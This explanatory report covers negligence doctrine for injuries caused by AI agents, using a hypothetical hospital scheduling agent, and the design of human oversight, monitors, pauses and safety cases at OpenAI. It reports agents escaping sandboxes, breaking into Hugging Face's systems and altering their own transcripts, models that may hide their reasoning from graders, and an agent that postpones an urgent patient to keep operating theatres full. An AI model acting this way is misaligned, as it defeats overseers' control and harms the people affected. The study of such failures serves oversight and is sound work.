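The duty stage matters because a judge can end the case there before a jury hears it. Arizona and Wisconsin have removed foreseeability from this stage, while New York judges look closely at the facts of each case.

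In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand described breach with a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

$$B<PL,$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P$ is the probability of an injury without it and $L$ is the size of the loss. Suppose a doctor's check on each postponement would cost £4, and an injury costs £500,000. The exact chain of events that harmed the bowel patient might have had a one-in-a-billion chance of happening at any one postponement. That makes $PL$ a twentieth of a penny, so the check looks like a waste of money. But the check would also catch other wrong postponements. If one postponement in 10,000 injures somebody, $PL$ is £50 and the developer should have included the check.

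Courts have good reason not to insist that the exact pathway to a harm was foreseeable, because one precaution often blocks thousands of pathways and its value depends on all of them together.

### A paraffin lamp and a burning rat

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street protected only by a tent and paraffin lamps. A boy climbed down, and after he came out he knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The Scottish court found nobody liable, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, disagreed because the workers should have foreseen that a child might burn himself on a lamp. It didn't matter that the burns came from an unforeseeable explosion. The Lords added that a defendant is not liable for an injury of a different kind from the one it should have foreseen.

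An American court had already reached a similar result in *United Novelty Co. v. Daniels* (1949), after a man died while cleaning a machine with petrol near a gas heater. According to Fletcher Law Office's *Rat on Fire*, his family said that a petrol-soaked rat ran from the machine towards the flame and set off an explosion. The family won at trial, and the employer appealed. Rane (2024), in *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI*, explains that the employer was still liable because an explosion was a foreseeable result of using petrol in that room, even if the rat's role was not.

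Courts don't always describe the harm so broadly. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), a worker in an English factory knocked a cement cover into a vat of very hot liquid. The heat caused a chemical change that nobody knew was possible, and a minute or two later the liquid erupted and burned a man nearby. The Court of Appeal accepted that the employer could have foreseen a splash but not an eruption, so the man lost his claim. Yet a splash would also have burned him, so the eruption seems to have been just another pathway to the same injury.

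### The theatre agent in court

The patient's lawyer would argue that delayed surgery is the most obvious harm a scheduling agent can do. The developer had rewarded the agent for keeping operating theatres full, so it should have expected the agent to postpone patients whose operations might leave gaps. It could probably have caught the mistake by testing the agent on invented patients, or prevented it by requiring a doctor's approval. The nurse's note and the surgeon's abandoned inbox were, like the rat, an odd route to a harm the developer should have prevented anyway.

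The developer's lawyer would reply that "delayed surgery" is too broad, because every schedule delays somebody. On this view, the developer could have foreseen that the agent might rank two patients in the wrong order, but not that it would treat a routine note as proof that an urgent patient wasn't ready. As in *Doughty*, the second is a different kind of event. The agent had also passed thousands of tests, and the hospital had let changes take effect immediately and sent warnings to an inbox nobody was reading. In a state like New York, the lawyer would ask the judge to dismiss the case at the duty stage.

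The patient has the better argument about foreseeability. The developer's best chance is to argue that it did not breach its duty of care, because a company can foresee a harm, take reasonable care to prevent it and still fail.

The law professor Ryan Calo has imagined a harder case. A hybrid car learns that it is more fuel-efficient when it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs its engine overnight in the garage, and the fumes kill the family in the house. The designers expected crashes but, in Calo's words, quoted in Chief Executive's *AI Tests Tort Law*, "did not in their wildest nightmares imagine" carbon monoxide poisoning. If the relevant type of harm is a crash, these deaths were unforeseeable. But engines running in closed garages have killed people for about a century, so an engineer asked to list bad ways of charging a battery might well have thought of this one.

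### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that nobody can justly be held responsible for what some machines do. In his view, people are responsible for a machine only if they can control it, which requires knowing roughly how it will behave. The maker of a machine that keeps learning after it is sold can't predict this, even in principle, so it would be unjust to hold the maker responsible. The machine can't bear responsibility either. Matthias called this a responsibility gap, and thought society must either give up such machines or accept the gap. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) similarly claims that some AI systems do not meet the foreseeability requirement for legal liability.

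Matthias's argument depends on machines that keep learning during use, but most current models' weights stay fixed. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) suggests that safety rules will probably forbid learning after certification where it could affect a dangerous system's behaviour, and that unpredictability is the more realistic problem. Matthias's argument also assumes, without enough support, that a maker who can't predict what a machine will do can't predict what sort of harm it might do.

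Even where a gap exists, the law has ways to compensate people. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of strict liability, which doesn't require the injured person to prove fault. Lior (2024) argues in *Holding AI Accountable* that existing doctrines and insurance have been adequate for AI so far. Kim (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a “Black Hole” for Human Agency* that the main difficulty is that many people's decisions contribute to one injury, and that calling AI "unpredictable" distracts from this.

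### Opacity as a design choice

Abungu objects to treating unpredictability as a fact of nature. Engineers always choose which parts of a problem to leave out. Someone designing a coffee machine, for example, might specify that it turns water and beans into coffee but ignore where the water comes from. AI developers similarly choose large neural networks because they perform well, although people can't easily read them, and reinforcement learning, which leaves the model to find its own way to earn a reward. Abungu thinks it would be unfair to let developers escape liability because of unpredictability that their own choices produced.

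He answers the objection that opacity is intrinsic to such complex systems by saying that developers could have chosen alternatives, such as decision trees and rule-based systems. These can't do most of a language model's work, so the realistic alternative to an opaque agent is often no agent. This weakens his claim that developers traded away readability, but not his conclusion, because a developer who can't make an agent predictable can still decide whether to sell it to hospitals and what it may do there without approval.

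Abungu proposes a fairly modest reform. At the duty stage, judges would treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable. Juries would still decide breach and proximate cause. In his example, an agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority and the patient dies. Some courts might currently dismiss the case because nobody could have anticipated that particular scheduling error. Under Abungu's rule, the family would reach a jury, although they could still lose. The rule covers only personal injury, so it wouldn't have helped Hugging Face.

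### Known unpredictability

Rane argues more directly that if developers know their models behave erratically, then erratic behaviour is itself a foreseeable risk. In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack beside his neighbour's property and ignored repeated warnings that it might catch fire. It did, and the fire spread next door. He argued that he wasn't clever enough to understand the danger, but the court held him to the standard of a reasonable person. Rane thinks that developers likewise can't excuse a model's erratic behaviour by pointing out that it has always been erratic, and that they should release such a model only with reasonable precautions, "if at all".

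Taken literally, this argument goes too far, because "something unexpected may happen" describes every possible accident, and foreseeability would no longer limit liability. The argument is much stronger when the known behaviour is specific. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, a developer can hardly claim that nobody could foresee an agent breaking into another company's systems during a hacking test.

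AI's invention of court cases is a foreseeable failure, because courts have already caught many lawyers relying on invented cases. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief that cited six decisions that didn't exist, and anyone who has heard of that case can foresee the same type of mistake. Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, try to show that the failure is a foreseeable engineering risk by using a highly simplified mathematical model, in which an AI's answer switches from correct law to fabrication at a step they can calculate. This is weaker evidence, because they chose the model's numbers themselves, and being able to calculate a switch in a toy example doesn't mean that a lawyer could predict one in ChatGPT.

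Relying on what developers know can also discourage them from looking for dangers, because looking produces evidence that they knew. Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, observes that the people best placed to foresee harmful AI behaviour have the least incentive to do so. She suggests presuming that AI is unsuitable for decisions with a significant risk of harm unless developers rebut this by publishing their analyses and using independent testers. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls liability "actively perverse" in some respects, since society relies heavily on developers to discover the risks. He wants government institutions or neutral experts to investigate models in advance.

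### Liability by the reason for the failure

*Bridging the Gap Between Tort Law and Unforeseeable AI Errors*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, argues that AI makes unusual errors that don't fit legal categories based on foresight. It proposes basing liability on the reason for the failure instead, and requiring developers to track the provenance of their workflows. For the theatre agent, a court might ask whether the error came from the developer's reward, the hospital's settings or the nurse's wording, and make the responsible party pay.

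Basing liability on the cause of a failure is attractive when somebody can find the cause. But METR and Redwood's investigators left important questions about OpenAI's agents unanswered, even with far more help than an injured patient would get. Such a rule therefore also needs a provision for unexplained failures. If patients lose their cases whenever nobody can find the cause, developers benefit from keeping poor records.

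In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a California hotel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the warning sign the law required in place of one. Nobody saw what happened, so their family couldn't prove that a lifeguard would have saved them. The court made the hotel prove that its failure hadn't caused the deaths, partly because a lifeguard would also have been a witness. Abungu cites the case to support his own proposal, but it applies even better to a developer that kept no logs.

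### Whether such liability can change anything

Tort scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating object that liability for unforeseeable harm is unlikely to make anyone more careful. People can't take precautions against harm they can't anticipate, so the threat of paying for it seems pointless as well as unfair. Abungu calls this argument persuasive but incomplete. Liability also compensates the injured, and it may encourage general precautions, such as using more transparent models.

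The liability rule can also affect how widely a company sells its product. The legal economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1980 that under negligence law, people who take reasonable care don't pay for the harm they still cause, so they may do too much of a dangerous activity. Suppose the theatre agent earns its developer £100,000 a year from each hospital, but its strange failures cost patients there an average of £150,000 a year, even with every reasonable precaution. The developer pays none of that under negligence law, so it gains from every sale. Strict liability would make it pay for the harm and lose £50,000 a year per hospital, which gives it a reason to sell fewer agents or fund research into why they fail.

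To make that decision, the developer only needs to estimate the total harm, perhaps from a trial in ten hospitals, without predicting how any of it will happen. The approach works less well for rare disasters, because a small trial won't reveal them and a company can't pay more than it owns.

### Recent American rulings

American cases from 2025 bear on the question without settling it. In May, a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims go ahead in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother's suit over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether his death was foreseeable. Restrepo and colleagues report that a New York court also allowed negligence and product-liability claims to continue in *Nazario v. ByteDance*, which concerned the design of an algorithm.

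In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software and awarded about $243 million against it. Tesla had argued that the driver should have been paying attention. The product-liability case depended largely on how a human driver would use the system, and an inattentive driver is much easier to foresee than a new strategy invented by an agent. Abungu (2026) still describes injuries by autonomous agents as something courts will soon have to deal with.

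### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly includes software. Claimants must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove negligence. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

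Proving a defect in an opaque model would often be impossible for a patient, so the Directive helps in several ways. Courts must presume a defect if the developer fails to hand over evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, which could include parts of the EU AI Act. In technically complex cases, a court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if two conditions hold:

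1. Even after the developer has disclosed its evidence, the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving the point.
2. The claimant shows that the point is likely.

The preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The bowel patient could therefore succeed by showing that the agent probably had a defect, without identifying which computation went wrong. The developer could still try to prove that the agent had no defect.

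The Directive also keeps a defence for unknowable defects. A developer escapes liability if it proves that no one could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge when the product went on the market or while it remained under the developer's control. In 1997 the EU's Court of Justice interpreted an older version of this defence strictly, applying the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time rather than what the company or its industry actually knew.

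Emergent misalignment shows how hard the defence could be to apply. No published research had warned of it before 2025, but a simple experiment would have revealed it. If "discoverable" includes simple experiments that nobody had thought of, the defence would rarely succeed. If the word covers only what published knowledge would have led an expert to check, developers of new kinds of model could use the defence more often. Either way, a developer that keeps updating its model can't rely only on what people knew at launch.

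Member states may also remove the defence in some circumstances, as Finland and Luxembourg did under the previous directive. A patient's chance of compensation for an unforeseeable defect may therefore depend on which country's law applies.

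## Designing human oversight for failures no one foresaw

Liability can compensate the bowel patient after the agent has hurt her, but human oversight is supposed to prevent the harm, or at least make sure that somebody notices and remedies it. Preventing harm and remedying it are different jobs, and laws and company policies often require "human oversight" without specifying which is required.

### Control and oversight

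*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight. Control prevents failures. People set it up before a system runs or exercise it during operation, for example by writing software that stops the agent from moving urgent patients, or by having a doctor approve each change. Oversight mostly detects failures, corrects them or gives people a reason to avoid them next time, through audits, incident reports, appeals and liability. An alarm for unusual behaviour is also oversight, but it can prevent a failure only if someone can then use a control, such as a stop switch.

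Fixed rules can control a system only if designers can define in advance what it may do. This requires a well-understood system and enough feedback about its state, as with electronic fuel injection in cars. If the setting keeps changing or the system can do almost anything, designers can't specify all the limits, so a person has to judge its actions as they happen. That person must understand the actions and be able to intervene in time. Manheim and Homewood doubt that anyone can do this for AI-written changes to complex software, because even the programmers who maintain it often don't know what a change will affect.

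Oversight after the event depends on someone recognising the failure, and correcting it depends on being able to reverse it, as banks often can with a fraudulent payment. Reviewers may miss a mistake because they are tired or because they don't know what that kind of mistake looks like. Further review helps with the first problem but not the second, which is the usual one when nobody foresaw the failure.

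Supervision can also stop working when people start using a system differently. A self-driving car may rely on a passenger to take over in heavy rain, but that fails once parents send their children to school alone in it.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

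- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice anomalies and unexpected performance,
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output,
- interpret the output correctly,
- ignore, override or reverse the output, and
- stop the system safely, with a button or something similar.

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other features, two competent people must usually confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it.

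The list mixes control with oversight. Its first item is the hardest because people must notice behaviour that nobody told them to expect. Manheim and Homewood complain that the Act relies on oversight without evidence that it will work or a clear definition of what it involves.

The first high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026. An amending law that entered into force that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

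### How well people supervise machines

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Operators who rarely do the work by hand also lose the skill, yet they have to take over when something has gone wrong and the work requires more skill than usual. If a company installs a computer because it decides faster or better than people, operators can't check each decision in real time and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

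Experiments with AI have found similar problems. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

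A 2025 study of Polish clinics fits Bainbridge's point about lost skill. Before doctors began using AI to help them find growths called adenomas, they found at least one in 28.4% of colonoscopies. After they became used to the AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. The researchers compared two periods rather than running an experiment, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

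Human supervisors can still be useful. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But when the people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to beat both. A theatre nurse who knows which blood tests can wait has something to add that a manager who sees only the finished list may not.

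In 2022, Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies ask, and that the policies can make faulty algorithms look acceptable and shift blame onto the staff who use them. He proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify that use and provide evidence that its form of oversight works.

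A hospital could get some of this evidence by planting wrong postponements in practice lists and counting how many the doctors catch. If they catch 60%, and the agent makes 20 harmful postponements a year, about eight will still reach patients. The real number could be higher, because the hospital can only plant mistakes that somebody has thought of.

### Limiting what a failure can damage

Even when nobody can predict how a harm will come about, designers can limit how much damage it does. The hospital could let the agent postpone at most two patients a day and keep the previous list so that staff can restore it. A fault that goes unnoticed for three days would then affect at most six patients, whatever caused it. But theatres will sometimes stand empty because the agent has used up its two postponements for the day. The limit also can't undo an injury, and nobody can recall confidential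 information once it has leaked.

Designers often add several barriers in case one fails. If three barriers fail independently, each once in 100 attempts, all three fail together once in a million attempts. If they share a weakness that disables all of them once in 1,000 attempts, the combined failure rate is about 1,000 times higher. OpenAI's sandbox had such a weakness, because many supposedly separate runs used the same internal service.

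Since the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI has put two separate layers of network isolation around high-risk work. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's new security requirements have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research."

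### Widening use in stages

If new kinds of failure are likely, designers can limit early use of a system so that failures appear while few people are using it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a few employees tried a model that could work on one task for a long time, which gave it more opportunities to do things they didn't want. They saw failures that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests, added a monitor that could interrupt a session, and then restored limited access.

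OpenAI tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. But replaying old failures can't show how well a monitor will catch new ones. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it realised that other agents had broken into Hugging Face.

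Designers should decide before each stage begins what would make them stop it, because it is easy to excuse each failure as it happens. Suppose a hospital will accept one harmful postponement per 1,000 lists, and decides to stop the trial if it sees three or more in the first 1,000. An agent that just meets the standard has about an 8% chance of being stopped anyway, while one that causes harmful postponements five times as often has about an 88% chance of being stopped.

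Releasing a system in stages delays its benefits for later users. It is also a poor way to catch very rare failures and failures that occur only when many copies of the system are running. About 1,200 agents used the message board before the attack on Hugging Face, and a trial with five agents might never have produced the attack.

### Making a pause the default

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff investigated an alert and let the test continue. Under the company's new rules, on-call teams are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish conclusively within 30 minutes that a monitor's highest-priority alert is false. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's September training guidelines add that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges such an alert in time.

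By November, OpenAI also had a central system called Control Room, which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks requests to frontier research models until it is working again, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, a Russian news report. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a problem, and staff then have another 30 minutes to assess it, so an agent could keep working for about an hour before staff decide whether to stop it. That would have been quick enough to interrupt the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted days. The monitor can also order a stop itself, which removes most of the delay.

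OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Reviewing alerts also takes staff time, and when dangerous runs are rare, most alerts are false, so staff may come under pressure to clear them quickly. A company could guard against hasty reviews by having someone else recheck a random sample of cleared alerts.

Stopping can be dangerous too. If the theatre agent stops halfway through rearranging the list, two patients may be booked into the same slot, so the hospital should make it return to the last list that a person approved.

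A rule that favours pausing also needs somebody who can enforce it when the people running the project disagree. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its 2025 policy on dangerous capabilities, a group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations that the company's leadership can reject. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an earlier version, argues for giving such groups a veto. It cites the Challenger launch, which engineers could advise against but not block. It also warns that a company can easily ignore a veto it isn't committed to honouring.

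Under OpenAI's September guidelines, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review each training run, and any one of them can stop it. This is an improvement on advice, but they all work for a company that wants to finish the model. In a hospital, an independent veto would belong to a patient-safety officer who can switch off the agent and doesn't report to the manager responsible for keeping the operating theatres full.

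Internal overseers also depend on their employer for their jobs. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that OpenAI accused them of breaking its rules on sensitive information and denied that the dismissals were related to their safety concerns. The researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking up. OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified, but even justified dismissals could have that effect.

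In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months to examine, among other things, whether training encouraged models to work against their developers and whether monitors would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they will have less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. Investigating and publishing are forms of oversight in Manheim and Homewood's sense, but the assessors would also need a veto to exercise control.

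### Keeping records that the system cannot change

Because some agents in the Hugging Face attack altered their own transcripts, OpenAI now recommends write-once storage, which lets a system add to a record but not edit it. It also wants to be able to trace every later use of a misbehaving model's output, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. Such tracing would help with cases like the goblins, where one model's answers became training examples.

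Keeping complete records increases the amount of confidential data to protect. A hospital that stores a copy of every note its agent reads, for example, must limit who can see the copies. Even a complete record may not explain an agent's behaviour, because the reasons the agent wrote down may not be the ones that produced its actions. OpenAI recommends against giving the automated graders used in training access to a model's chain of thought, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide its intentions. Designers who follow this advice give up a chance to correct bad reasoning so that it stays visible.

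### When nobody finds the cause

In January 2013, lithium-ion batteries failed on two Boeing 787s within nine days, one on a parked aircraft in Boston and the other during a flight in Japan. Regulators grounded the fleet. Boeing had estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours, but both failures happened before the fleet had flown 100,000. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two failures in that many hours would have been about 1 in 20,000.

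Engineers couldn't find the root cause of the Boeing 787's battery failures, so Boeing considered about 80 possible causes and changed the design to address them all. It improved the insulation between the battery's eight cells, tightened the limits on charging and put the battery in a steel box with a pipe that carried smoke out of the aircraft. American regulators approved the changes in April 2013 and the aircraft returned to service. The NTSB later concluded that the Boston fire began with a short circuit inside one cell, but could not establish what caused it. In January 2014 a cell overheated in another 787, at Tokyo's Narita airport, and the box contained the damage.

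It was reasonable to return the 787 to service because engineers knew what a battery failure could do, even though they didn't know what would cause one. A battery contains a limited amount of energy. Boeing could test whether the new box would hold by making a battery overheat inside it, and the next battery to fail would behave in much the same way.

A sandbox may not contain an AI agent as reliably as a box contains a battery fire, because an agent can search for weak points. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet three days after the company began repairing the service they had misused in July. OpenAI can test its sandbox by having agents try to escape, much as a battery box can be tested by setting fire to a battery inside it. But the next model will probably be better at escaping than the one tested. The harm an agent can do also has no fixed maximum, since it depends on what the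 agent can reach.

Boeing's approach transfers best to systems that can do little to affect whatever contains them. If the theatre agent can only suggest changes, and separate software prevents anyone from postponing an urgent patient without a doctor's approval, the hospital may be able to keep using the agent after an unexplained failure. The hospital should block every plausible cause, as Boeing did, and keep the restrictions even if nothing goes wrong for a year. If the agent needs broad freedom to be useful and nobody can find out why it injured someone, the hospital should stop using it, because there is no good reason to expect the failure won't happen again.

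### OpenAI's pauses and its reasons for resuming

OpenAI faced a similar decision several times in 2026:

| What OpenAI stopped | When | What it did before resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in its research systems that could run code or use tools with internet access | After the discovery of 20 July | Set up a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work separately |
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | For two weeks, announced on 18 August | Strengthened and attacked its own research systems, and extended its monitoring |
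| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August | Was running smaller experiments to gather evidence about the models' behaviour and its safeguards |
| Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Tested its defences with teams of agents, repaired the flaws they found and cut off live internet access |

OpenAI's last training pause began after a model in training used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI's monitor caught this incident, which is some evidence that the new monitoring works. During the tests that followed, agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes and reach the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company said it found no route agents could "trivially exploit" while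 also hiding from its monitors.

This is weaker assurance than the 787 had, because an outside regulator decided when the aircraft could fly again, whereas OpenAI judged its own repairs. In August it wanted "more evidence of alignment" before starting its largest run, but its announcement didn't state how much would be enough. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in an earlier pilot review, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

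By 1 December, OpenAI was proposing industry-wide rules that would require companies to show they had adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass an agreed level of capability. The test for the first level would focus on whether people could still monitor the models. The proposal would set stopping rules in advance but leaves open who would enforce them. OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that such scores are hard to compare between companies and miss some improvements in reasoning.

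### Safety cases and hazards that nobody listed

OpenAI also wants developers to justify each training run in writing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. British operators of offshore oil platforms have had to produce safety cases since the 1990s. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release. A hospital's safety case would have to show that the doctors who approve the agent's changes catch enough of the bad ones.

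OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documents would cover how training discourages bad behaviour, how the sandbox contains it and how monitors detect it. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. The guidelines don't cover how models are used after training, though by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for any research task in which a model acts as an agent.

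A safety case can cover only hazards that somebody has thought of. If OpenAI had written one for its sandbox in April 2026, the company would probably have left out messages between separate runs, and might have become more confident without improving safety.

Safety cases can also fail because people leave hazards they have already identified unresolved, a problem that better imagination wouldn't fix. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft with a recently completed safety case, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left about 40% of the hazards on their own list unresolved.

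One reply to the objection is that a safety case can rest on barriers instead of a list of hazards. If agents can't reach the internet, developers don't need to predict what they would do there. This argument would have been wrong in April, because OpenAI's barrier had an unknown flaw. But even without knowing about the flaw, the developers could have asked what would happen if the barrier failed, and asking could have led them to add a second barrier.

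OpenAI's guidelines also require a colleague to write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team must answer it. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by Bu Shuqing, adds that the company must have a plan to pause every affected run if a new discovery might invalidate the safety case. A dissenter may well think of hazards missing from the safety case, as Yudkowsky did at Schmidhuber's talk. The plan to pause helps only after a new hazard has appeared, so it works best where the first failure will be small.

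Developers can also estimate how often their safety cases miss a serious hazard. If a company has written ten safety cases, and three were found within a year to have missed such a hazard, it should assume roughly a 30% chance that the next one will too, however convincing it looks. That risk may be acceptable for a training run with no access to the outside world, but it would be far too high for an agent that can move urgent patients without asking a doctor.
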